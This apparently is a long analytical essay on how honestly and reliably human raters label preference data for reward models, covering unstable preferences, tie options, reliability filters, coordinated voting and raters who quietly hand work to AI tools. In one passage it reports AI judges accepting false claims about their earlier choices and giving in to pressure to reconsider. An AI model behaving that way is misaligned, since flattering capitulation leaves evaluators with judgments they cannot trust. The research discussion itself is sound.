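Almost all of this evidence comes from people who knew what they wanted. The experimenters told each bidder what the prize was worth and each student which amount was ideal, so any misreport was easy to spot. Raters have to work out their preferences by reading, and an answer that looks like a misreport may be a hasty judgment. The experiments provide little evidence on whether a clearer screen would make anyone read more carefully.

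Participants in the experiments also risked only their earnings from a single session if they made a mistake. A contract worker may depend on the income for months, under a vendor whose standards are unclear. No experiment with a show-up fee reproduces the fear of suspension, which could outweigh any on-screen text about labels.

Students may resemble other people only in some respects. Freer and colleagues found that parents and students were about equally honest under deferred acceptance, at 26 and 22 percent, but students more often made the most obvious mistake, ranking their favorite school below first place when their priority guaranteed them a seat there. If raters resemble the parents, more of their misreports may be deliberate, and a simpler screen might prevent fewer of them than it would among students. The people recruited through Prolific, who are probably more like contract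 raters, understood less at the outset than the Cornell students did and gained less from better descriptions.

Experts may not do better. In Rees-Jones's survey, students with weaker academic records were more likely to say they had ranked strategically, but Freer and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test were honest less often. A well-paid specialist may be better able to understand the rules and also more inclined to look for a way around them.

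A developer could fill part of this gap by testing its own raters. It could randomly assign each rater a favorite email and pay a dollar if that email gets the label, with no other bonus. Half would decide the label alone, and half would take part in a majority vote. The developer would know each rater's assigned favorite, so it could count the wrong answers under each design and each set of instructions. The test would show whether raters understand the screen, but not whether they would report their own opinions as faithfully as assigned ones.

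## Raters without a settled preference

Li's definition of obvious strategy-proofness assumes that a rater has a settled preference to report, but outside an experiment a rater may not have one. If Omar alone decides the label, and he prefers the polite email on Monday and the curt one on Thursday, the protocol is obviously strategy-proof on both days but produces opposite labels.

### Three limits under one name

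The phrase "bounded rationality" can refer to at least three different limits on a rater, and obvious strategy-proofness addresses only one of them.

| Limit | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing that honesty pays | Omar prefers the polite email but picks the curt one, wrongly expecting to gain by it | An obviously strategy-proof protocol, or a clearer description of the rules |
| Judging with error | Omar misses a wrong date in the polite email | More time, more raters or an expert |
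| Having no stable judgment | Omar changes his mind by Thursday, though he has learned nothing new | A sharper question, or leaving the pair out |

The mistakes in the auction and prize experiments belong in the first row. Errors of judgment and unstable judgments are hard to tell apart because both make a rater's answers vary.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters repeat their choices. Ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of cases. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

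Leaving ties aside, a rater who leans toward one response in every pair and picks it 80 percent of the time would give the same answer twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of repeated pairs. A rater who has a firm view on 36 percent of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest would be equally consistent, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish the two raters, because both would give three identical answers 52 percent of the time. Asking often enough would reveal which responses the first rater prefers, but the second rater has no preference to reveal on 64 percent of the pairs.

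Raters answer some questions much more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point, even with the responses in reverse order. Combined preferences can also be stable even when individual raters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split a set of human preferences about advertising in AI responses into random halves, and the halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1.

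### From no attitude to a genuine preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It places answers on a range from *non-attitudes*, which people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion, to *genuine preferences*. Between these are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they carry some information but may change with the wording. The paper adds *measurement artifacts*, where the rater seems to have misunderstood the task or not read the response.

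A search of PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, found 44 cases in which one rater scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Category | Example of one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
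| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine but not yet firm | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

The researchers sorted the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view on the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. Some of those reversals may have been careless clicks. The table also can't show how common reversals are, because it leaves out everyone who answered consistently.

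Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for locating an answer on the range:

- ask the same question again later;
- ask it in different words;
- reverse the order of the two responses;
- compare the rater's answers to different questions about the same value.

As they acknowledge, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass all four checks while answering a different question from everyone else. Ruth could also pass dishonestly, by always choosing the shorter email whatever she thought of it, because the checks measure only whether answers are stable.

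The rewording check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

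*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the rating guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72 on a scale that corrects for chance, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. A developer who rewrites the instructions to make it obvious that honesty is the best strategy may therefore also change some honest raters' answers.

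### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of a random selection of that rater's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign that the rater scored the theme consistently.

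The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

A rater can have a high ratio without being unstable, because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones gets a higher ratio than one who scores the whole theme near 100. Filtering might therefore remove some of the more discerning raters, and the link between consistency and severity might come partly from the measure itself. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half of raters changed the majority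 verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

The results also concern a narrow task. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that its raters were all based in the United States, worked in English and judged prompts instead of AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering a panel that has authority over the system would also favor the members with stricter views, which is hard to justify as quality control.

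### Choice blindness

People may not notice when someone else changes their answer. Psychologists call this *choice blindness* and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested it on a rating task with 50 people recruited through Prolific.

Each person made 20 comparisons of two AI responses. After each of 10 comparisons, a new page showed only the selected response, with a question about why it was better. Four of these pages showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

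Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. In 21 percent of cases, they defended the response they had rejected with details that appeared only in it. In 34.5 percent, their reasons matched the response they had chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either response.

The experiment shows that people easily lose track of what they chose. It doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary, because the swap came afterwards, and the explanations that matched the original response suggest that many weren't. Losing track is a problem for a developer who wants raters to verify the promise "the email you choose is the one we will mark as better." If Omar sees only the stored label afterwards, he may not notice that it is wrong. He needs a record, made when he answers, that shows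 both emails with his choice marked. If a preview repeated only the selected email, raters would probably miss many wrong clicks for the same reason. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both responses in view, which might make swaps easier to notice.

AI judges have a related weakness. Wu asked fifteen language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, to choose a response and give reasons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. When the models gave no reasons for their first choice, one model's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, though six still almost never accepted the claim. Open pressure was far more effective, with the median model giving in 91.4 percent of the time when Wu described its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider.

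Wu also trained two small reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with about 16 percent of labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger. Yet reversing 10 percent of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on comparisons with unaltered labels by only 0.9 percentage points.

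The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. If 73 of 100 raters choose the polite email and a random tenth of the labels flip, about 68 labels still favor it. The score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78, but the polite email still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The effect also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30 percent with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Raters without a settled preference are probably most common on the close pairs.

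### Honest raters and a wrong label

Suppose the polite email is better, and a developer has 100 raters on flat pay. Of these, 70 read both emails and form a view, and 70 percent of those are right, so 49 prefer the polite email and 21 prefer the curt one. The other 30 have no view and pick whichever email is on the left.

| Position on the screen | "Polite" | "Curt" |
|---|---|---|
| Polite email on the left | 79 | 21 |
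| Curt email on the left | 49 | 51 |
| Random order for each rater | 64 on average | 36 on average |

When the curt email is on the left, a vote of the whole pool gives the wrong label. If the developer instead picks one rater at random and tells her that her answer will be the label, the protocol is obviously strategy-proof, but the label is wrong 51 percent of the time.

Nobody in this example has misreported. Raters who prefer one of the emails choose it. The 30 without a view are indifferent between the labels, so the worst result of either answer is as good for them as the best result of the other. Every answer they could give is therefore obviously dominant, including one based on the screen layout.

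Probably fewer than 30 percent of human raters always choose the first response. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where responses appeared in random order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. If 30 percent of them had always chosen the first, the second would have been chosen only 35 percent of the time. However, the even split doesn't rule out equal numbers of people who habitually choose the first and who habitually choose the second.

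Thirty percent is not unusual for AI judges. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided a median of 40 percent of AI judges' choices, with a range of 8 to 84 percent across runs. The favored position also varies. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favored the first response on average, while the three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favored the second.

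Random order turns the position habit into noise. The polite email then wins on average, but the reward model learns a score gap of 0.58 instead of the 0.85 it would learn from only the 70 raters who have a preference. Shuffling doesn't help when raters choose by a feature of the responses themselves. If the other 30 pick the shorter email because it is quicker to read, the curt email wins by 51 to 49 in any order. AI judges tend to favor longer responses instead. When people in *PRIMEAPE* called a comparison a tie and the AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 percent of the time.

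### Does removing misreports still help?

A defender of obvious strategy-proofness could reply that removing deliberate misreports is an improvement even though no protocol removes every kind of error. To test this reply on the example, suppose that, under a bonus for agreement, 15 of the raters who prefer the polite email answer "curt" because they expect most others to. In a variant, five of those who prefer the curt email answer "polite" because they expect courtesy to be popular.

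| Order | Misreports | "Polite" | "Curt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 switch to "curt" | 49 | 51 |
| Random | None | 64 | 36 |
| Curt email on the left | 15 switch to "curt" | 34 | 66 |
| Curt email on the left | None | 49 | 51 |
| Curt email on the left | 5 switch to "polite" | 54 | 46 |

With random order, the reply is right, because removing the misreports corrects the label. With the curt email always on the left, removing them shrinks the margin but leaves the label wrong. In the variant, the misreports cancel part of the position habit, so removing them turns a right label into a wrong one. This last row shows that more honesty doesn't guarantee better labels while another bias remains. Developers still shouldn't rely on misreports to cancel a bad layout. They should shuffle the order first, which takes almost no effort.

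The reply also leaves out a drawback of the criterion. Obviously strategy-proof designs make little use of extra raters, and asking more people is the usual remedy for random error. With random order, one rater drawn from this pool is right 64 percent of the time, a majority of three 70 percent and a majority of eleven 83 percent. About five in every 100 raters would have to switch from the right answer to the wrong one before a majority of three did no better than one honest rater. If misreports are rarer, the vote produces better labels, at three times the price. Where raters' judgments are shaky and few raters have a reason to lie, a developer should probably put its effort into improving the judgments.

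### A button for "no preference"

Giving undecided raters a tie option seems an easy way to keep their guesses out of the data. Many raters use this option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments were "about the same".

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) explains that if indifferent raters have no such button and choose at random, the reward model misjudges how strong preferences are. In the example, the button would replace a 64 to 36 split with 49 votes for the polite email, 21 for the curt one and 30 ties. The developer would learn that most raters with a preference favor the polite email, and that many raters have no preference.

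Whether honesty stays obvious depends on what the "no preference" button does. Suppose Omar decides alone, has no preference between the two emails, and wants the system to learn something from the pair. If pressing the button discards the pair, honesty gets him the result he likes least, so he does better by inventing a preference. If the developer instead records a tie and trains on the pair, he loses nothing by being honest, provided he values a tie as much as either label. A rater who prefers one email can still get that label by choosing it, so honesty is obvious for her too.

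With several raters, the button could remove a rater's vote and leave the decision to the others. Honesty is then obviously dominant for an undecided rater, who is content with either label. Majority voting still fails the test, because the button changes nothing for raters who have a preference. In a sequential veto, an undecided rater can pass, but the developer should record her pass separately from that of someone who likes the polite email.

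A "no preference" button can fail if raters earn less for pressing it. If a developer pays 10 cents for a choice and 5 for "no preference", perhaps to discourage laziness, an undecided rater earns more by making up a preference. A vendor creates the same incentive if it drops raters who press the button too often. With equal pay, a bored rater can press it without reading, but she could already click the left-hand response without reading, which does more damage.

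An "about the same" button identifies only raters who know they have no preference. It misses those who construct a preference on the spot, because they believe they have one. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", but when they called one response slightly better, they chose the same side three days later only 59 percent of the time.

### Teaching raters how to prefer

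A developer can also try to make raters' judgments steadier by teaching raters how to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of getting people to choose the way a training formula assumes they do.

Participants learned a simple driving game on a grid. Each move subtracts at least one point, a coin adds one, reaching the goal adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. Under the *partial return* formula, people prefer the route with more points so far. Under the *regret* formula, they prefer the route that gives up less relative to the best possible play. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the goal does well on partial return and badly on regret.

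The first study displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that matched the target formula.

| Study | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
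|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantity had a large effect, but a developer can do that only when it already knows how many points everything is worth. Training also worked, except that training on regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired people out. Rewording the question helped only for partial return. In a further experiment where the game included chance events, neither new question moved choices significantly toward its intended formula. The training and rewording groups were small, and choosing between routes is much simpler than comparing long AI responses.

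Choices that fit a formula better didn't always produce a better reward model. When people learned to choose by partial return in the original game, their choices matched that formula far more often, but the reward function trained on them performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the partial return formula, which can't always recover the true rewards from the choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences and leave the underlying preferences alone. This is reasonable in their game, since everyone had learned the same points. But the trained participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for those who had learned regret and 4.2 for those who had learned partial return. Many in the partial return group seem to have followed a rule they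 only partly accepted.

Coyne's roles help to decide when it is acceptable to train raters in the developer's standard. A rater who acts as an extension of the developer is supposed to apply that standard, so the training makes her answers more accurate. On a public panel with authority over the system, the same training would replace the judgment the developer asked for. Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a panel member who has adopted the developer's rule can report her new preference honestly.

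A developer could look for the difference by asking panel members to judge some pairs twice before the training and once after it. If the training mostly settles pairs on which they had contradicted themselves, it has given them judgments they lacked, but if it reverses answers they had given consistently, it has replaced judgments they already held.

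## Checking whether raters report honestly

A developer can't tell a false answer from a sincere one by looking at the record, because both are recorded as a click on one of two buttons. Before launch, the developer can test raters by assigning them preferences and checking who reports something else. Once real work begins, the developer has to rely on indirect signs of false reporting, many of which also appear in honest raters with unusual tastes.

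### A pilot with assigned preferences

In auction experiments, researchers can detect false bids because they tell each bidder what the prize is worth. In a pilot, they can detect false answers from raters in a similar way, by randomly assigning each rater one of two emails as her favorite and paying her a dollar if it gets the label. If she chooses the other email, they know she has given a false answer, whether by mistake or on purpose.

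Raters should be asked "Which email do you want us to mark as better?" If they were asked which email is better, a rater assigned the curt email as her favorite could sincerely answer "polite" because she thinks the polite one is better. A false answer should also cost raters the same amount on average under each protocol. Suppose the pilot compares a lone rater with a majority vote of three. A false answer always costs the lone rater her dollar, but it costs a voter hers only when the other two split, which happens half the time if their favorites are random and they report them honestly. Paying voters two dollars makes the average cost equal. Otherwise, lone raters might report honestly more often because they had more to lose.

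Suppose 25 percent of raters answer falsely under the current protocol, and the developer hopes that a new one will cut this to 10 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall, and accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists. Each version then needs

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.175 × 0.825) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 100 raters.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, and 0.175 is the average of the two rates. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 10 to 5 percent, would take many more raters, about 435 per version.

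The formula assumes one answer per rater. Extra answers from the same rater help less than answers from new raters, because a person who misunderstands the rules tends to do so repeatedly. If the correlation between one rater's answers is 0.5, collecting ten answers from each person reduces the number of raters needed from 100 to 55, and no number of answers reduces it below 50.

The pilot should use the real project's pay rules, because a rater who is honest when paid only for the label may not be when also paid for agreement. Testing someone like Ruth takes more work. The developer could assign her a favorite in each of 20 pairs, fit a small reward model to everyone's answers, and pay her extra if that model favors short emails. The developer could then count how often she chooses a shorter email over her assigned favorite.

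### Changing a rule that raters cannot see

In the real project, the developer no longer knows what raters want. It can instead change a part of the protocol that raters can't observe, tell them about the change, and see whether their answers shift. If honesty is obviously dominant and raters understand this, their answers shouldn't shift, because an obviously dominant strategy stays dominant in every protocol that looks the same to the rater.

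Suppose the developer keeps only unanimous pairs and announces that it will now ask five raters about each pair instead of three. The possible results of Omar's answer stay the same, so he has no reason to change it. To test this, the developer can move a random half of its raters to the five-rater version and compare the two halves on the same pairs. But if raters earn a bonus for agreement, an announcement that the other raters are now lawyers instead of students may change which answer pays best, and Dana would have a reason to change hers.

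Nobody appears to have run this test on raters, but a similar experiment used a music player. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) analyzed how 657 people behaved over two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second session, some people were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others were told that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third group was told nothing new. Every group heard randomly selected songs. People told about likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among people told about listening time.

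Cen and colleagues argue that participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted can't explain all of the results. The message about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who saw it gave about three fewer likes than those who were told nothing. The half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, and they used player controls that the instructions hadn't mentioned more often.

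The experiment found no strong evidence that the announcements had more effect on people who expected recommendations. This result fits the strategic explanation less well, because the others had nothing to gain from changing their answers. Some participants may have taken the announcement as an instruction. The experiment also shows only that people adapt their feedback to the announced rule, which is weaker than showing that they misreport, because clicking "like" more often isn't lying. A developer who copies the design should include some raters whose answers have no consequences. If those raters change their answers as much as the others do, the wording of the announcement is probably responsible.

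If answers don't shift between the two rules, that doesn't show that raters are honest. Raters who click without reading don't react to rules, and neither do raters who missed the announcement or didn't believe it. A rater may also tell the same lie under both rules. Small shifts are also easy to miss. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent in how often raters choose the shorter email, the developer needs about 1,565 independent answers under each rule.

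### Telling strategy from noise

Showing raters the same pair twice, or with the order swapped, reveals noise, but Ruth can pass both checks by always choosing the curt email. Unlike noise, strategic answers like hers lean one way and change when the protocol's rules change.

The developer can distinguish Ruth from someone who honestly likes curt emails only by removing her reason to steer training. For one batch, it could promise to send the chosen email to the student and keep the answers out of training, and then do both.

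| Rater | Same pair a week later | Responses in swapped order | Batch kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no settled view | Often changes | Often changes | No steady shift |
| Always picks the left | Same choice | Picks the other email | No shift |
| Honestly likes curt emails | Same choice | Same choice | No shift |
| Ruth | Same choice | Same choice | Chooses "polite" more often |

This comparison works better for groups than for individuals. If one rater chose 14 curt emails out of 20 before the promise and 9 out of 20 after it, the change could still be chance. The developer might therefore be able to show that steering is happening but not which raters are doing it.

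### Estimating reliability without known answers

Gold questions need an answer key, and developers can't write one for every prompt. They can instead use statistical methods to estimate which raters to trust from the raters' answers alone.

For ordinary users, Cai and Li propose a method that uses two AI models, one known to be better than the other. Each comparison shows the user one response from each model, and more attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across users and estimating each user's level. The developer then drops the users who score lowest.

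Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. In one test, a model trained on all the answers beat its starting version 63 percent of the time, and one trained only on answers from the top 80 percent of users did so 67 percent of the time. Across their four main tests, filtering users this way added one to six percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both responses in a comparison came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

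The simulated users took their opinions from a single reward model, so attentive users never disagreed about taste the way real users do. Cai and Li point out that a user who chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with a mild preference, or only 20 percent attentive in a population where everyone prefers that model. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's plain style half the time gets the same score as a user who chooses at random, and the filter removes her. Cai and Li suggest estimating separate preference rates for groups such as mathematicians and chemists, which helps only if the users with minority tastes coincide with a group the developer has thought of.

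Other methods compare raters with one another. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has one hidden true preference. Their algorithm estimates these preferences from the votes, scores each rater against the estimates, uses the scores to revise the estimates, and repeats until the results converge. In a simplified two-answer version, a vote from a rater who is right with probability q gets the weight log(q / (1 − q)). The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 percent of the time, so one 90-percent rater outweighs five 60-percent raters.

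With 10,461 pairs from 227 raters, the method raised one small model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but another model's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The share of pairs classed as ties, which training excludes, rose from 12 to 29 percent. Some raters received very low scores mainly because they had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but the algorithm still treats dissent as error. Suppose three raters always prefer polite emails and two always prefer curt ones. The algorithm learns that the two dissenting raters are usually "wrong", and because it also learns how each person errs, it can count their votes for a curt email as evidence for the polite one. That is reasonable for a dosage question, where a person who is reliably wrong is informative,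 but on a public panel it means that members' votes can count against the option they chose.

The checks for noise offer some protection against mistaken removals. Before removing low-scoring raters, a developer can show them some pairs again. If they repeat their choices as often as everyone else, they probably have different tastes or are steering, rather than being careless. Mistaken removals do happen. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes internal documents from a large data vendor, some of which labeled workers as "cheating" or "mistakenly banned".

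### When raters learn about the filter

Both methods assume that raters behave the same way whether or not they know about the filter. If Dana loses work when her score is low, her best answer is the one that raises her score. Under Huang and colleagues' method, she would guess the consensus, as she would if she were paid a bonus for agreement. Under Cai and Li's method, she would guess which response came from the stronger model.

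Honesty was obviously dominant for Omar when he cared about one label and decided it alone. With the filter, it no longer is, even if the filter never affects his pay. Suppose he decides 100 labels alone, and the developer deletes all of them if he looks unreliable. An honest but unusual answer on the first pair could, at worst, lead to the loss of all 100, whereas a conventional false answer could, at best, lose him only that one label.

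Keeping the filter secret isn't a good solution, because raters talk to one another and notice who is removed. A developer can instead promise that scores won't affect pay or future work, and calculate them only after the project ends. That removes Dana's reason to give answers that pass the filter, but not Omar's.

A filter based on consensus can also fail suddenly. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the system that the social network X uses to let volunteers rate notes on misleading posts. The system removes raters who consistently disagree with its final decisions. In the simulation, this removed most of the saboteurs, who marked down every helpful note, while they were rare. But once they made up about 12 percent of raters, they shifted the consensus itself without needing to coordinate, and the system published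 no helpful notes. Reward models don't use this algorithm, so the 12 percent figure doesn't carry over to them, but any filter that measures raters against their own consensus has some such breaking point.

### Groups of raters

Obvious strategy-proofness gives some protection against coordination, because no group can make every member strictly better off by deviating from honesty. Li proves this in one line by considering the first member to deviate.

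Hold any random draws fixed, and write D for the outcome of the group's plan and H for the outcome if they had all stayed honest. When the first member deviates, D is one possible result of her deviation and H is one possible result of her honesty, so

best result of deviating ≥ u(D) > u(H) ≥ worst result of honesty.

Obvious dominance rules this out, so no such group can exist.

The proof depends on every member gaining, and on u including everything they gain. Suppose Dana alone decides a label, for a flat $3, and doesn't care which email wins, while a "curt" label is worth $2 to Ruth. If Dana chooses "curt" as a favor, she loses nothing, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because only Ruth gains. If Ruth pays Dana $1 to choose it, both gain $1, but the theorem doesn't rule this out either, because the payment comes from outside the protocol and so isn't included in u.

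Some features that make honesty obvious also make votes easier to buy. A buyer needs to pay only one person when a lone rater decides, but may need to pay two in a majority vote of three. A rater who is told in advance that her answer will be the label also learns that she has something to sell. Omar could use the record that lets him check his label to prove to a buyer how he voted. A developer worried about this could assign each pair only when the rater is ready to answer, and let an auditor check the labels instead of giving raters a record to keep.

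Most of the recent evidence on coordinated rating comes from public leaderboards, which rank AI models by users' comparisons and often use the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added simulated strategic votes to more than 100,000 real ones. Strategic votes making up less than 2 percent of the total were enough to move many models up two or three places, and votes on pairs that didn't include the favored model could also help it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of votes can change which model ranks first.

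Such figures partly reflect how close the leading models are, since a tiny change can swap the order of two nearly equal models. Near-ties also matter for a reward model, even though it doesn't rank models, because a system trained with a low β nearly always writes the top-scoring response. A developer can check how much its own system depends on any one group of raters by refitting the reward model without each vendor's team, or each cluster of raters who vote alike, and comparing what the system then writes.

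*Gaming Consensus* (2026) studied real data from X's Community Notes. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median quality scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7 percent over the publication threshold. X has since deployed countermeasures. The study calculates what a group could achieve, but it doesn't document groups of paid raters doing this to a reward model.

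### One person with several accounts

Extra accounts fall outside the theorem for a different reason. The theorem takes the list of participants as given, and extra accounts make that list wrong. Suppose Ruth controls all three accounts in a majority vote. Each one reports the email she prefers, so she gets her label every time without giving a false answer.

A random draw is also vulnerable to people who open several accounts. On a panel of 100 people, each member has a 1 percent chance of deciding a given pair. If one of them holds five accounts, the panel appears to have 104 members, and that person's chance rises to 4.8 percent. Flat pay also gives Dana a reason to open more accounts, since each one earns the full rate even if she clicks blindly. Reliability scores may make the problem worse, because accounts that always agree with one another look dependable.

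People keep several accounts for ordinary reasons. In the survey that followed the music experiment, some participants told Cen and colleagues that they used different accounts for different moods. In paid rating, the concern is people who return after a ban. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes *Inc.* magazine's investigation of Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Former contractors said the company struggled to keep out people who submitted worthless work, some of whom came back after it removed them. Scale AI disputes the account and says its safeguards caught such work before it reached customers.

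No aggregation rule solves this, so developers have to control who takes part. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the defenses of the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which include tests for automated voting and limits on votes from one internet address. Fleisig and colleagues recommend requiring voters to log in and be verified. A public panel is easier to protect, because the developer can invite named people from a register instead of accepting whoever signs up.

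### Raters who pass the work to an AI tool

A rater can also let an AI system choose. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that they had used AI on evaluation tasks and that internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

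Neither report establishes how common the practice is. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who pay online workers for written answers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it. The respondents weren't a random sample, and nine of the 155 participants admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

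The researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast work, and 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such signals are unreliable and that acting on them can penalize honest workers. AI use is even harder to detect in comparisons, because a click has no writing style. Asking raters to explain their choices would provide some text to examine, but they could use the same AI tool to write the explanation.

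The checks described so far may even favor raters who use AI. A good AI judge is likely to get clear-cut gold questions right, repeat its choices more consistently than a tired person, and side with the stronger model. The filters would then score Dana as more reliable if she delegated than if she read the emails herself. If all three raters on a pair consult the same tool, the developer gets one opinion and pays much more for it than if it had used the tool directly.

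Unusually high agreement between raters is one warning sign. If two strangers agree on 95 percent of pairs that usually divide people, they may be using the same tool, sharing answers or working from the same desk. They may also think alike, so the developer should investigate further rather than dismiss them.

Obvious strategy-proofness offers little help when raters delegate their work to AI, because delegating saves effort and no payment based only on answers can make that effort obviously worthwhile. A developer can at least make it safe for raters to admit using AI. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned about AI use because workers told them. A box marked "I used an AI tool for this one", with the same pay and no effect on future work, would remove the financial reason to hide it, and the developer could then leave those answers out of the human data. But raters would also learn that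 delegating pays as well as reading, so the developer would probably have to limit how many such answers it pays for. A rater who had reached the limit would again have a reason to leave the box empty.
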